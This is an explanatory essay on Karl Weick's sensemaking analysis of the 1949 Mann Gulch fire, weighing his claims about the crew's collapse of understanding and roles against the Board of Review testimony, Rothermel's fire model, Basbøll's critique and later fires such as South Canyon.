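# Karl Weick's analysis of the Mann Gulch fire and the collapse of sensemaking

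## The Mann Gulch fire and the sources Weick used

Karl Weick (1936–2026) was an American psychologist who studied organizations and spent most of his career at the University of Michigan. Butcher (2026), in an obituary for the Academy of Management, reports that he died on 21 May 2026 and made his name with the idea of "sensemaking". Sensemaking is the process by which people build a workable account of what is happening, largely in retrospect and with one another. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), an article in the journal *Administrative Science Quarterly* (ASQ), Weick applied the idea to a wildfire that killed thirteen men in Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949. He wanted to know why organizations unravel and how people could make them more resilient. He argued that the crew's understanding and its structure of roles collapsed together, a breakdown he called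 a cosmology episode. In ASQ's *Remembering Karl Weick*, his colleague Gerardo Patriotta wrote that many in the field consider the article its finest piece of writing. Weick's argument rests on his interpretation of about two hours of events on a hillside.

### The afternoon of 5 August 1949

Mann Gulch is a small, funnel-shaped valley that opens onto the Missouri River about 20 miles north of Helena. On 4 August, lightning started a fire near the top of the ridge on its south side, and a lookout reported the smoke at 12:25 the next afternoon, in 97-degree heat. There was no road. The district ranger, Robert Jansson, and his supervisor sent for smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country to reach a fire while it is still small. The Forest Service had run its smokejumper program for about ten years without a death.

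Speed was also official policy. Under the 10 a.m. policy, crews had to control any reported fire by ten o'clock the next morning, and a fire that burned longer could reflect badly on the local ranger. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), which sets common standards for American fire agencies, has a guide to the gulch for visiting crews. Its *Stand 1* dates the policy to 1936, though histories more often give 1935. The spotters on the plane thought Mann Gulch was a ten o'clock fire (Weick writes "10:00 fire"), one that a crew expected to surround and isolate by that hour.

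The plane left Missoula at 2:30 p.m. with sixteen jumpers. One got sick and flew home. The other fifteen jumped between 3:50 and 4:10, near the head of the gulch and about half a mile north of the fire. Their foreman was R. Wagner "Wag" Dodge, and William Hellman was second in command. Nine of the other thirteen were in their first season as smokejumpers, and Dodge knew only three of the crew by name. The air was so rough that the pilot climbed before dropping the last of the cargo, which scattered. The crew's only radio fell free and smashed. Earl Cooley, the spotter who directed the drop, later blamed a worn static line, the strap that pulls a parachute open.

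At about 5 p.m. Dodge heard shouting from the direction of the fire and crossed the gulch to find James Harrison, a Forest Service guard who had been fighting it alone. Hellman followed with the crew. Dodge disliked being so close to the head of the fire, and at about 5:20, according to NWCG's *Stand 2*, he sent the men back across to the north side and down toward the river, where they might attack the fire from behind. He and Harrison returned to the cargo for food. From there Dodge saw the fire "boil up" and hurried after his crew, which had meanwhile split into two groups.

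Dodge caught up with his men at about 5:40, took the lead and put Hellman at the rear. Five minutes later he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch below them and was coming up their own slope, 150 to 200 yards away. Firefighters call this kind of change from a slow, manageable fire to a fast, violent one a blowup. Dodge turned the men around without explaining why. At about 5:53 he told them to drop their heavy gear, but not all of them did so at once. Two minutes later the front of the line came out of the trees into open grass. Dodge stopped, lit the grass with a match and called the men into the patch his fire was burning.

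Someone answered, "To hell with this, I am getting out of here!" Nobody joined Dodge. Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey climbed straight up beside his fire, squeezed through a crevice in the rimrock (the band of cliff below the ridge top) and found shelter in a rockslide on the far side. Eldon Diettert, who had climbed with them, went around the crevice and died. Hellman got over the ridge but was badly burned. Dodge found Joseph Sylvia alive, also with bad burns. Both died in a Helena hospital the next day. The other eleven victims died in the gulch, and only Dodge, Sallee and Rumsey survived.

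### Why the men could not outrun the fire

*Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993) reconstructs the last twenty minutes, one stretch of the route at a time. Richard Rothermel, a Forest Service scientist in Missoula, had built mathematical models that predict a fire's speed from its fuel, moisture, slope and wind. He applied the models to each stretch using survivors' accounts and evidence from the site.

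| Leg | Distance (yards) | Wind near the ground (mph) | Fire (ft/min) | Crew (ft/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fires to the turnaround | 400 | 5 | up to 120 | walking toward the fire |
| Turnaround to dropped tools | 450 | 7.5 | 170–280 | about 170 |
| Dropped tools to escape fire | 240 | 9–13 | 360–610 | about 360 |
| Beyond the escape fire (slowest men) | 100 | 15–20 | 600–750 | about 400 |

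The men sped up on every leg, but the fire sped up more, partly because they were leaving the forest. Trees slow the wind near the ground, and the fuel beneath them is heavy and burns slowly, whereas cured grass in the open burns about as fast as the wind can push it. The slope, up to 76 percent toward the ridge, slowed the men and helped the fire spread. Dodge's seemingly prudent route, away from the timber and toward lighter fuel, took the crew onto the ground where the fire would run fastest.

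Rothermel estimated that the crew was about five minutes ahead of the fire when they turned around, one minute ahead when they dropped their tools, and half a minute ahead when they reached the spot where Dodge lit his fire. If they paused there for 15 seconds, their lead fell to 15 seconds. At 400 feet a minute, a man would need 45 seconds to cover the next 300 feet. The main fire, moving at 600 feet a minute, would cover the same distance in 30 seconds, making up the 15-second lead and catching him 100 yards beyond Dodge, where the two lines on Rothermel's graph meet.

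The neat result of this calculation is only limited evidence that the figures are accurate, because Rothermel worked backwards to get the men's speed from where the bodies lay and how long Dodge thought they had lasted. He took the finishing time from a victim's watch. He calls the figures "reconstructed estimates" and says that nobody can verify them. The general result is more reliable than the individual numbers, because a grass fire moving at 600 feet a minute is going nearly seven miles an hour, and very few people can hold that pace uphill over loose rock in smoke.

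### The escape fire, and who could hear Dodge

An escape fire burns off the fuel before the main fire arrives. Dry grass burns out in seconds and leaves a blackened patch that the main fire has to pass around. A person lying there still gets heat and smoke from the sides but is not in the flames. The method suits grass, but Fred Stillings, who ran the smokejumper program in the region, said that it would not work in the heavy timber where his men usually fought fires, and that as far as he knew they had not been taught it.

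Dodge's fire burned straight up the slope toward the ridge, although a strong wind was blowing up the gulch and should have pushed the fire that way. Rothermel suggests that the column of hot air rising from the main fire was directly overhead for a moment and cut off the wind. He adds that Dodge lit the grass with book matches, which are hard to keep alight in a breeze. Sallee, however, testified that the wind was strong all the way up that side, so the momentary calm remains a guess. The direction of spread matters because people continued to ask after the disaster whether Dodge's fire had caught his own men. Sallee and Rumsey both said that it had not hindered them, and a fire that climbed to the ridge would mostly have missed the men running along the slope.

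Dodge said that when he looked up from trying a second match, "an area of 100 feet square" was ablaze, meaning 100 feet on a side, or 10,000 square feet. NWCG's *Stand 4* gives the area as only "about 100 square feet", which is ten feet by ten and would hardly have saved one man. In *An analysis of Dodge's escape fire on the 1949 Mann Gulch Fire*, Alexander, Ackerman and Baxter (2009) went back to the documents, photographs and fire models and arrived at 0.2 acre, with flames about 10 feet high sweeping around it. Wildfire Today, a fire-news site, reports the dimensions from their paper as roughly 120 by 86 feet when the main fire arrived. An oval of that size covers about 0.2 acre, which was enough room for everyone. Dodge lay on his side with a wet handkerchief over his mouth while three gusts of hot air almost lifted him off the ground, and he stood up without burns.

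It is less clear how many men refused this refuge. Weick writes that Dodge ordered the crew to lie down in the burned area and "No one did", which would mean that all fifteen refused. The testimony in the transcript of the U.S. Forest Service's *Board of Review of Mann Gulch Fire* (1949) does not support this. Dodge said that he explained his plan to the men nearest him, at least eight of them, and that the tail of the line was about 150 feet back. Sallee thought that only he, Rumsey and Diettert were really close, though some others were not far off. Rumsey was a little way behind Dodge and heard no order over the roar of the main fire. Sallee heard "Up this way" and thought it meant he should follow the edge of the new fire. He understood what Dodge wanted only when he looked back from the top of the ridge.

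The bodies of four men lay farthest up the gulch, 375 yards beyond Dodge. Rothermel calculates that if they had stopped to watch him light the grass, they would have had to run the rest of the way at about 560 feet a minute, which was nearly impossible on that ground. If they had kept moving from where the crew dropped its tools, they would have needed about 460 feet a minute, which is extraordinary but more plausible. He cannot rule out either possibility, but he thinks the four were probably ahead of Dodge and never with him.

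Some of the men surely did refuse. One said so aloud, and Dodge kept hollering from inside the burn at men who ran past him. He insisted that those within 50 yards must have understood him. Sallee also thought the others had made a clear choice, although he had stood next to the burn without understanding the plan himself. Weick's analysis treats all the men alike, but a fair count would have several rejecting an order, several more mishearing it or never hearing it, and perhaps four out of reach.

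### From the Board of Review to Weick's lecture

The Board, made up of five Forest Service officials, met in Missoula from 26 to 28 September 1949. They flew over the gulch and walked it with Dodge, then took testimony on whether the men should have jumped, whether Dodge should have seen the danger sooner, and whether he had done all he could to get the crew into his fire. They found that those in charge had not disregarded the risks, and concluded that the men would have lived if they had heeded Dodge. The report is dated 29 September, one day after the hearings closed, which many people thought was too quick. Parents of the dead sued unsuccessfully.

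The hour of the deaths is disputed. Harrison's watch stopped at 5:56, which the Forest Service adopted as the official time, but another recovered watch read 5:42. Weick, following Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* (1992), writes that an official named A. J. Cramer persuaded Sallee, Rumsey and Jansson in 1951 to change their testimony about timing, and that nobody knows why the agency was so keen on a time near six. Jansson's story supports an earlier time. He had tried to walk up the gulch from the river, and NWCG says he ran back through flames at 5:18 or 5:20, ten minutes before the spot fires start in Rothermel's account.

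But the late time was on record well before 1951. Sallee told the Board in September 1949 that Dodge lit his fire at about 6:05. Dodge said that the main fire took about five minutes to pass and that his watch then read 6:10, which implies roughly the same time. If Dodge rejoined his crew at 5:40, as he said, nobody on that slope was dead by 5:42. Some of these clocks and memories are wrong, but which ones can no longer be determined. Weick's argument can still hold because it depends on the order of events, and the witnesses mostly agree on that. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for Rothermel's minute-by-minute schedule, which depends on the 5:56 time.

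Maclean was a retired professor of English at the University of Chicago who had fought forest fires as a boy and had seen Mann Gulch while it was still burning in 1949. He began collecting documents in 1976. Dodge had died five years after the fire, so Maclean took Sallee and Rumsey back to the gulch in July 1978 and had them act out what they had done. He checked their memories against objects still on the ground, including a rusted potato can from which Hellman had drunk and a wooden cross marking the spot where Dodge lit his fire. The two men remembered events before they got through the crevice less accurately than events after it, which is awkward for Weick's analysis because everything he needs to explain happened before. Maclean also worked for years with Rothermel and another modeler, Frank Albini, running their equations in reverse to find what kind of fire would fit the reports.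 He died in 1990 with the book unfinished, and his son prepared it for publication.

Weick came to the fire through Maclean's book. Susan Ashford, a Michigan colleague, told Butcher that when a book club discussed it at Weick's house, "you could see the light bulbs going off all around Karl's head". He presented his analysis in a lecture at Michigan in April 1993 and later revised the lecture into the article. Its account of the fire cites Maclean page by page, and even the Board's findings are quoted from Maclean. Weick defends this reliance by reviewing Maclean's methods and judging that they guard against 12 of 15 standard threats to validity. Maclean deserves the tribute, but the interviews, site visits and fire model are less independent than that count suggests, because Rothermel's inputs came largely from the same two survivors. Even with a good source, Weick could also have made mistakes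 in copying from it.

Weick made several factual mistakes. He writes that the crew landed on the south side of the gulch, where the fire was, but they landed on the opposite side. He wrongly calls Harrison a ranger. He gives 5:56 as the official time of death for all thirteen men, a few lines after noting that Hellman lived until noon the next day. He also writes that there had been "no deaths by burning among Forest Service firefighters" since Mann Gulch, but the Loop fire in southern California killed twelve members of the El Cariso Hotshots, a Forest Service crew, in November 1966. He may have meant only smokejumpers.

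Most of these errors do not affect Weick's argument, but two others are more relevant to it. Weick says that after refusing the escape fire the men "all ran for the ridge", whereas Rothermel has most of them running on up the gulch, some along the slope and some slightly downhill. Weick also lists the sight of Dodge and Harrison eating supper as they hiked toward the river among the things that lulled the crew. Sallee told the Board that the two men went to get something to eat while the crew set off toward the river, and that they caught up later. Knowing that his foreman had gone for food may have reassured Sallee, but he did not watch him eat.

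## How understanding and role structure collapsed together

Weick coined the term "cosmology episode" in a 1985 essay, *Cosmos vs. Chaos*, about people who work from computer displays. Someone who knows an event only through figures on a screen may get an incomplete or cryptic version of it, and may suddenly lose track of what the figures mean. Weick attributed this to flawed data and to limits on how much the people handling the data can take in, with each problem making the other worse.

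By 1993 Weick had extended the idea of a cosmology episode well beyond computer screens. Cosmology is the branch of philosophy that tries to understand the universe as a whole. Weick thought that everyone has a rough cosmology, because everyone assumes that events fit together and that change is orderly. In a cosmology episode, people suddenly feel that the universe is "no longer a rational, orderly system", and they lose both their understanding and the means of rebuilding it. The loss of those means distinguishes the episode from an ordinary surprise. A hiker who takes a wrong turn can check a map or ask a companion, but a person in a cosmology episode has lost such aids as well.

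Weick also called the experience "vu jàdé", the reverse of déjà vu. It is the feeling of never having been here before, not knowing where one is, and not knowing who could help. Other accident researchers had written of "fundamental surprises" and "incomprehensible" events. Weick objected that these labels describe how unlikely an event was but explain little about people's astonishment or why they cannot recover.

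### Why Weick asked about meaning

Weick thought the trouble began before the decisions that the Board of Review had mainly asked about. People can choose between options only once they have some idea of what is going on and what their own part in it is. He believed the men on the slope were losing both, and that until they got them back there was "nothing to decide".

Weick also disagreed with other organization theorists, who had conceded that preferences are unstable and that decisions are only loosely connected to actions, yet still put decision making at the center of their work. He argued that an organization can be good at making decisions and still fail because its members have misread the situation.

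Weick (2020), in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, praised a later study by Scott Snook that took the same approach. Snook analyzed an incident in April 1994 in which two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. He stopped asking why the pilots had decided to fire and asked what they had thought the situation meant. He came to the uncomfortable conclusion that he could have made the same mistake. This question is fairer to people who acted in good faith, but it is harder to answer when most of them are dead, as at Mann Gulch, where only three men could say what the situation had meant to them.

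### From a ten o'clock fire to an order that made no sense

The sequence begins on the plane, where the spotters judged the fire to be a ten o'clock fire. Weick claims that the men held on to this expectation, explaining away whatever did not fit, "until it was too late". He lists nine points at which events stopped making sense, and five of them account for most of the collapse.

The flames on the south side looked intense, but one of the jumpers, David Navon, was taking photographs, so the others concluded the fire could not be very serious. Then Dodge, the only one who had seen the fire ahead, turned the men away from the river, where they expected to be safe, and led them uphill at an angle, although the ridge was straight above. He told them to drop their tools, then lit a new fire in what looked like the only way out. When he called them into it, someone answered that he was leaving.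 Weick thinks the voice sounded like Hellman's. If it was Hellman, he was openly rejecting an order, although his job was to make sure the crew understood orders.

A confused person can normally check his impression with someone nearby. At Mann Gulch, the men barely knew each other, were yards apart in the smoke, and could hardly talk over the noise of the wind, flames and exploding trees. Each man therefore had to interpret a series of strange events alone, which is why Weick thinks the crew's understanding depended on its role structure.

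### Two breaks in the role structure

Weick counts the crew as an organization, even though the men barely knew one another, because he uses a minimal standard. He defines an organization as a set of interlocking routines, with roles that different people can fill. The foreman sizes up the fire, picks the trail, sets the pace and finds escape routes. The second in command walks at the back, repeats orders and checks that the men have understood them. The crew members clear a line around the fire. Weick remarks that if a group needs so little to become an organization, it may not take much for it to stop being one.

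The crew's role structure began to break down when Dodge sent the men toward the river under Hellman. Hellman was used to carrying out orders, and now he had to give them and look for escape routes. Nobody took over his usual job at the rear. The gaps between the men widened, they became unsure who was in charge, and Navon, by Weick's account, tried to take over as leader.

Dodge had at least formally repaired this break before the emergency began by retaking the lead and putting Hellman at the rear. Every order that baffled the men came after that, so the first break can explain their confusion only if its effects lasted. They may have lasted, since the line was still strung out when Dodge lit the grass, but Weick does not discuss the repair.

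Weick places the second break at the order to drop tools. A crew in retreat is already under strain, and a firefighter who throws away his tools may wonder what he is now. Weick imagines him concluding that he is an endangered person in a world of every man for himself. On this reading, the men discarded their organization along with their equipment, so Dodge no longer had any authority over them when he called them into the ashes. Whatever the men actually did with their tools, only about two minutes passed between the order and the escape fire. For Weick to be right, a change of identity had to take hold in that time among men who were hurrying uphill and did not all hear the same things.

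### Freud on panic

Weick uses Sigmund Freud's book on group psychology, first published in English in 1922, to explain what happened next. Freud argued that panic follows the breakup of a group, whereas earlier writers such as William McDougall had argued that panic causes it. In an army, Freud thought, emotional ties to leaders and comrades make the danger seem small. When those ties dissolve, each man faces the danger alone, it looks larger to him, and he panics. The men stop listening to orders, and each looks after himself.

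In Weick's account, the smokejumpers had been in danger before, but perhaps never as members of an organization that was breaking down. As the line stretched out, each man had less explanation of what was happening and less support from the others. The men grew more afraid, stopped thinking, and fell back on the most primitive response, which was to run.

Weick cites the survivors as support. He thinks Sallee and Rumsey's sticking together and Dodge's continued concern for his crew helped all three control their fear. But three men selected because they survived are weak evidence for this. Diettert climbed with Sallee and Rumsey and still died. Sallee and Rumsey's route is also a simpler explanation for their survival, since they went straight up to the ridge while most of the others probably ran on along the slope. Running was also little evidence that a man had stopped thinking, because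 a grass fire was coming up behind him and he did not know what Dodge's fire was for.

### The loop, and how to break it

Later in the article Weick turns this story into a general mechanism. Sociologists had argued that shared meanings and frameworks of roles and rules produce each other. People who understand a situation in the same way can settle who does what, and settled roles help them to go on understanding it in the same way. Most of this work described growth. Weick pointed out that the process can also run in reverse: a loss of role structure reduces shared meaning, which weakens the role structure further. This is a deviation-amplifying loop, a circle of causes in which a change in one element comes back to enlarge the same change. (At one point he writes that more shared meaning leads to "less elaborate" roles. This must be a slip for "more elaborate", since otherwise the loop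 would correct itself.)

His remedy is to keep one of the links direct and make the other inverse. There are two ways to do it:

- **Less meaning leads to more structure.** Men who no longer understand what is happening pay more attention to one another and re-establish who is leading and who is following. The stronger structure then helps them to understand.
- **Less structure leads to more meaning.** Men who have lost touch with the group try harder to work out the situation for themselves, then use what they have learned to rebuild the group. Weick thinks that Dodge, Sallee and Rumsey may have done something like this.

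Weick gives no numbers, so the following example is invented. Suppose a crew is 10 points short of its normal role structure, and each full trip around the loop multiplies the shortfall by a fixed factor. A negative shortfall means the crew has overcorrected.

| Multiplier | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
| −0.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
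| −1.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 |

The multiplier is the product of the two links' strengths. It is positive if both links are direct and negative if one is inverse. The loss dies out only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. At −1.2, each of the crew's swings is larger than the last. The men might become so busy regrouping that they stop watching the fire, then so busy watching it that they scatter.

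An inverse link is therefore not enough for stability. It isn't necessary either, because a direct loop with a multiplier of 0.8 also settles down (10, 8, 6.4 and so on). Weick overstates his case when he calls his mixed loop "the only pattern that can maintain resilience". He describes swings in which attention to roles crowds out attention to meaning and then the reverse, but he never explains what would make them shrink. Each correction also takes time, and the crew had about ten minutes between turning around and reaching the escape fire.

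### Basbøll's check against Maclean

In *Multiple Failures of Scholarship*, Thomas Basbøll compared Weick's article with Maclean's book and concluded that Maclean contradicts Weick about both the ten o'clock expectation and the panic.

Maclean writes that "until an hour before the end" the smokejumpers expected a night of hard work that would ease by morning. Basbøll suspects that Weick took this to mean almost until they died. But the men were in the gulch for only about two hours, and they spent the first collecting their gear. An hour before the end is roughly when Dodge and Harrison looked at the fire, judged that the thick forest near it could be a "death trap", and gave up the plan of attacking the fire head on. Weick reports this remark in his summary of events but does not use it in his analysis. Maclean describes the crew after the change of plan as "still happy", though less blissful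 than when they had hoped to be finished by morning, and a longer job also meant more pay.

Basbøll is right that early on, the men stopped expecting to finish by ten o'clock, since they were looking forward to extra pay. But looking forward to extra pay also suggests that they did not expect a blowup. This supports a weaker version of Weick's claim, that the crew thought the fire was manageable until it was very close.

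The crew's limited view of the fire is enough to explain their mistake, without assuming they were stubborn. In an extract from Maclean's book published by the University of Chicago Press, neither Rumsey nor Sallee could see the fire on their own side of the gulch when Dodge saw it. They saw smoke coming over a hogback, a narrow ridge directly in front of them, and the main fire across the gulch looked much the same as before. Weick uses the crew's belief as a reminder that "positive illusions" can kill people, but the two men were not under an illusion, because the ridge blocked their view.

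Maclean reports that the survivors denied panicking. He thinks that "something like that is probably true", although the men were getting exhausted and confused. Near the end of the book he writes that after leaving Dodge they were suddenly without command or structure and "free to finally be afraid", and that, according to the evidence, they had not been afraid before. This sequence fits Freud's theory, in which a group loses its structure and then its members become afraid, although Basbøll argues that it reverses Freud's order. It does undermine Weick's timing, because if the group fell apart only after the men had passed Dodge, its collapse cannot explain why they passed him. Even the one loss of nerve that Weick describes in detail, when Rumsey collapsed "half hysterically" into a juniper bush, happened after that point, up at the ridge.

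Maclean cannot prove that nobody panicked. He relied on two surviving crew members, who remembered those minutes poorly and whom Weick would expect to have been among the calmest. Maclean also writes elsewhere that late in the race all the men had begun to fear death. But Weick's argument depends on panic before the escape fire, which he infers from his theory without citing a witness.

Three of Weick's claims hold up well: the crew was confused, the men had become separated, and several of them did not understand the order that would have saved them. Basbøll accepts the first two, and the testimony to the Board supports the third. These claims explain most of the refusals without assuming that the men panicked or held stubbornly to a belief. They also do not require that the losses of understanding and role structure made each other worse, which may have happened but is not shown in the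 record.

### Can the article be defended as theorizing?

Weick's defenders would say this misses the point of the article. Basbøll's blog post *Error and Blame, part 3* (2015) lays out their case in order to reject it. John Van Maanen called Weick's kind of work "style as theory." Barbara Czarniawska argued that research on sensemaking offers plausibility without promising certainty. James March went further and asked whether readers judge the credibility of Weick's stories any differently from that of Chekhov's. Weick himself compared his work to a collage that might someday become a mosaic.

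A theorist can use a story to show how a mechanism might work, and the mechanism may be worth studying even if the story contains mistakes. Weick said he wanted to illustrate a gap in the understanding of organizations. The loop he described does not depend on Mann Gulch, and researchers could look for it in other crews.

But Weick also wrote that the disaster "was produced by" the joint collapse of sensemaking and structure, and he used a checklist of threats to validity to argue that readers should take the data seriously. Those are claims about what happened to real people, and readers may check them. Some of his admirers also treated the article as empirical work. Basbøll notes that Sara Rynes, editor of the *Academy of Management Journal*, placed it among "the best of the best" in qualitative methodology. Basbøll replies to the defenders that some managers want to know what really happened,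 and that a story about mistakes on a hillside can distract them from the policy that put the men there. The defence works for the loop as a hypothesis, but not for the claim that the men panicked.

### Later versions of the mechanism

Whiteman and Cooper (2011), in *Ecological Sensemaking*, reanalyzed Weick's case and concluded that researchers had underrated the fire's physical side. People who know a landscape closely can read its subtle cues, and those who cannot are vulnerable without knowing it. Their explanation fits the fire record better than Weick's emphasis on roles, because the move from timber into cured grass mattered so much.

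In *Sensemaking Revisited*, Holt and Cornelissen (2014) accept several of Basbøll's corrections and treat Weick's version as a selective story told for its lessons. Their larger complaint, which draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, is that sensemaking research equates sense with regaining control. Heidegger held that people also grasp the world through moods such as anxiety, which, unlike fear, has no particular object, and that losing one's usual categories can open up new possibilities. Holt and Cornelissen read Dodge's escape fire as a moment when he let go of trained habits and acted without a settled frame. Dodge is a problem for Weick, because he lost the same expectations as his men and still thought clearly. But he told the Board that he had explained his plan to the men nearest him, which suggests he had a definite purpose.

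The Yarnell Hill fire in Arizona killed 19 members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots on 30 June 2013. They were a permanent crew that trained and traveled together, so Weick's explanation of Mann Gulch, that the crew was a loosely organized group of near strangers, does not fit them. In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway propose a different mechanism, the "trigger trap", in which conditions change so often that people keep restarting sensemaking and never reach a stable interpretation. At 2:02 p.m. forecasters warned of winds of 35 to 45 miles an hour, which did not arrive. At 3:26 they warned of winds of 40 to 50. The crew later left safe, burned ground for a ranch that they also considered safe, and the fire caught them on the way. An air tanker with 11,400 gallons of retardant was circling nearby, but its crew did not know where the hotshots were.

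The evidence does not fit the trap very well. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the hotshots may have mistaken an early wind shift for the event in the second forecast, or discounted the warning after the earlier false alarm. In either case, the crew settled on an interpretation too soon. The researchers worked from secondary sources, chiefly the official investigation, and interviewed no one who had fought the fire. Still, their case shows that a close-knit crew can misread a fire without first losing its cohesion. The communication failure they describe was between the crew and the rest of a very large operation.

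Orton and O'Grady (2016), in *Cosmology episodes*, examined 164 citations of Weick's term "cosmology episode" and found that researchers now apply it at many levels, from individuals to nations. They also describe the episode as a process in which people go on to improvise, make sense of events again and reach renewal. This makes the term more useful for studying recovery, but it loosens Weick's definition, in which people lose the means to recover.

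*From Sensemaking in to Sensemaking as Organizing* (Kuiken, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty for the loop. It traces how Weick came to treat sensemaking and organizing as two sides of one process, neither of which can be understood without the other. The 1993 loop requires that a crew's structure and its understanding be able to change separately, at least for a few minutes. If Weick's later view is right, a researcher cannot measure a crew's loss of structure, then its loss of meaning, and check whether one caused the other.

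## The order to drop tools

Weick placed the second break in the crew's role structure at the order to drop tools. This is the easiest part of his argument to check, because dropped tools stay on the ground, while nobody can measure how much structure or meaning a crew has lost. It is also the best-known part, usually retold as the men dying because they would not let go of their tools. Most of the evidence from Mann Gulch contradicts that version.

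### What the men did with their tools

Sallee carried a saw and said the others each had two tools. Diettert had a shovel and a pulaski, which combines an axe and a hoe on one head. Witnesses in the U.S. Forest Service transcript remembered the order differently. Dodge said he told the men to drop "all heavy equipment". Sallee recalled "Throw away everything that's heavy", first from Dodge and then from Hellman. Rumsey thought the order covered all tools. Dodge learned only later that the men had thrown away shovels and pulaskis too, so many of them did more than he had asked. A man who kept his shovel may simply have thought it wasn't heavy.

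Dodge told the Board that the men dropped everything on the spot, but he was at the front and had not noticed what they dropped. Sallee believed most of the men threw away all their tools, though some carried them farther up the hill and Harrison kept his. Rumsey said some "needed urging". He took the shovel from Diettert, who was still carrying both tools, and threw it away. Maclean adds that some men had already dropped theirs before the order came. NWCG's *Stand 3a*, the guide's page on this location, says the men "did not all respond" and leaves open whether they all heard the order.

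According to Rothermel, the official report placed all the tools within a 100-foot circle. If the circle was 100 feet across, a man moving at the crew's next pace, 360 feet a minute, would have crossed it in about 17 seconds. The men who were reluctant to drop their tools therefore did not keep them for long.

The circle probably did not contain quite all the tools. That evening Dodge and Sallee planted a shovel with a handkerchief tied to it on the river bank to mark the way they had come. Neither described going back to where the crew had dropped its tools, so somebody had probably carried the shovel past that point.

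Harrison, who had already spent four hours on the fire, is the clearest case of a man keeping his pack. Shortly before Dodge lit the grass, Sallee and Rumsey passed Harrison, who was sitting down with his pack still on. Rumsey could not say why Harrison had kept it. Jansson found Harrison's body the next morning a few feet from where Sylvia had waited for rescue, so Harrison had got up and gone about as far as Sylvia. The pack must have slowed him, but so did exhaustion, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

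### Weick's two explanations

In 1993 Weick argued that the men stopped being a crew when they threw their tools away, and so ignored Dodge's next order. Henry Thol, a retired Forest Service man whose son died in the gulch, had told the Board something similar in 1949: "whenever a soldier drops his rifle he is panicky." The chairman, C. M. Granger, replied that the men's leader had told them to drop their tools. Thol pointed out that Dodge had not meant the shovels. Granger thought the men might have been confused about what Dodge wanted.

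The testimony favors Granger in this exchange. Sallee saw no signs of panic and said the men "all seemed to act fairly cool". After the order, Hellman stopped and shouted at the men behind him to hurry, which was part of his job as second in command, and Rumsey relieved Diettert of the shovel. These acts are among the few things anyone saw between the order and the escape fire, and they do not look like every man for himself, though they don't show what the other men felt.

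Weick (1996), in *Drop your tools*, gave the opposite explanation, that 27 firefighters died after failing to drop the heavy tools that were slowing them down. This total combines the 13 deaths at Mann Gulch with the 14 at the 1994 South Canyon fire in Colorado. Weick therefore counted everyone who died at either fire as having failed to drop their tools, including men who, according to Sallee, had thrown all of theirs away.

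The change had begun a year earlier in *South Canyon Revisited*, a talk Weick gave to a workshop on firefighter safety. He said that some men at both fires had resisted the order and that this might be why they died. He cited Sallee and Rumsey for the claim that people at Mann Gulch "either threw away everything or nothing", but neither man said that. In Rumsey's story, Diettert gave up one tool and, as far as Rumsey said, kept the other.

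Both explanations assume that tools are an extension of a firefighter's identity, a premise Weick (2001) made explicit in *Tool retention and fatalities in wildland fire settings*. If that is true, some members of a crew could be slowed because they keep their tools, while others become disoriented because they drop them. The two explanations therefore apply to different victims. The 1996 version covers only those who were still carrying their tools, and very few at Mann Gulch were. Many men there did drop their tools, as the 1993 version requires, but no witness said that doing so changed how he saw himself or Dodge.

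Basbøll noticed the reversal and objected that dropping tools seems to have had no bearing on what happened at Mann Gulch. He pointed out that the 1996 article itself quotes Maclean's remark that some men had already dropped their tools, and that most of the crew did so and still could not outrun the fire. His conclusion may be slightly too strong, because of Harrison, but it is much closer to the testimony than "27 firefighters" is. In *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), he explained that such errors worry him because both theories of sensemaking and advice to organizations depend on Weick's analyses of fires. In this case, the advice is better supported than the history because the evidence for it comes from South Canyon, not Mann Gulch.

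### South Canyon

On 6 July 1994, firefighters were cutting a line downhill through dry Gambel oak on Storm King Mountain when the fire blew up below them. As they retreated, two colleagues yelled at them to drop their tools and run for the ridge. Near the head of the line, others stopped to get under their fire shelters, the reflective covers that American crews now carry. Twelve people died at the main site and two elsewhere.

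Some of them certainly kept their equipment. One of the dead still had a saw handle in his hand. Quentin Rhoades, who survived, had climbed about 300 yards before he realized that his saw was still on his shoulder. He then "irrationally" looked for a place to put it where it would not burn. (He found one, and his saw survived, though the others' saws burned.)

According to Weick, Ted Putnam, an equipment specialist at the Forest Service's development center in Missoula who analyzed the deaths, calculated in 1994 that the firefighters could have moved 15 to 20 percent faster without their packs and tools. That would save 39 to 50 seconds on a climb that took five minutes with a load. In *Findings From the Wildland Firefighters Human Factors Workshop*, Putnam (1995) wrote that 23 people had died since 1990 who "might have survived" if they had dropped their gear. His count excludes Mann Gulch,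 and by saying "might" he makes a more cautious claim than Weick does with his figure of 27.

Putnam thought the weight of the gear was only part of the problem. In *The Collapse of Decisionmaking and Organizational Structure on Storm King Mountain* (1996), he wrote that stress, fear and panic predictably destroy both clear thinking and organization. This is close to Weick's 1993 view of Mann Gulch. It also suggests that one reason people might keep a load that is slowing them down is that they are no longer thinking about it, which fits the case of Rhoades and his saw well.

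### Ten reasons for keeping a tool

The 1996 article lists ten possible reasons, which are easier to use when sorted by what has gone wrong.

| Problem | Reason | Why someone keeps the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The order fails to persuade | Listening | They cannot hear it |
| | Justification | Nobody explains it |
| | Trust | They do not know or believe the leader |
| They lack practice | Skill at dropping | They have only ever moved with tools in hand |
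| | Skill with the replacement activity | They are unsure how to do what comes next |
| They misjudge the danger | Social dynamics | The people ahead have kept their tools and look calm |
| | Consequences | They doubt that a lighter load will matter |
| The tool has a meaning | Control | Holding it makes them feel in charge |
| | Failure | Dropping it admits defeat |
| | Identity | Without it they are no longer firefighters |

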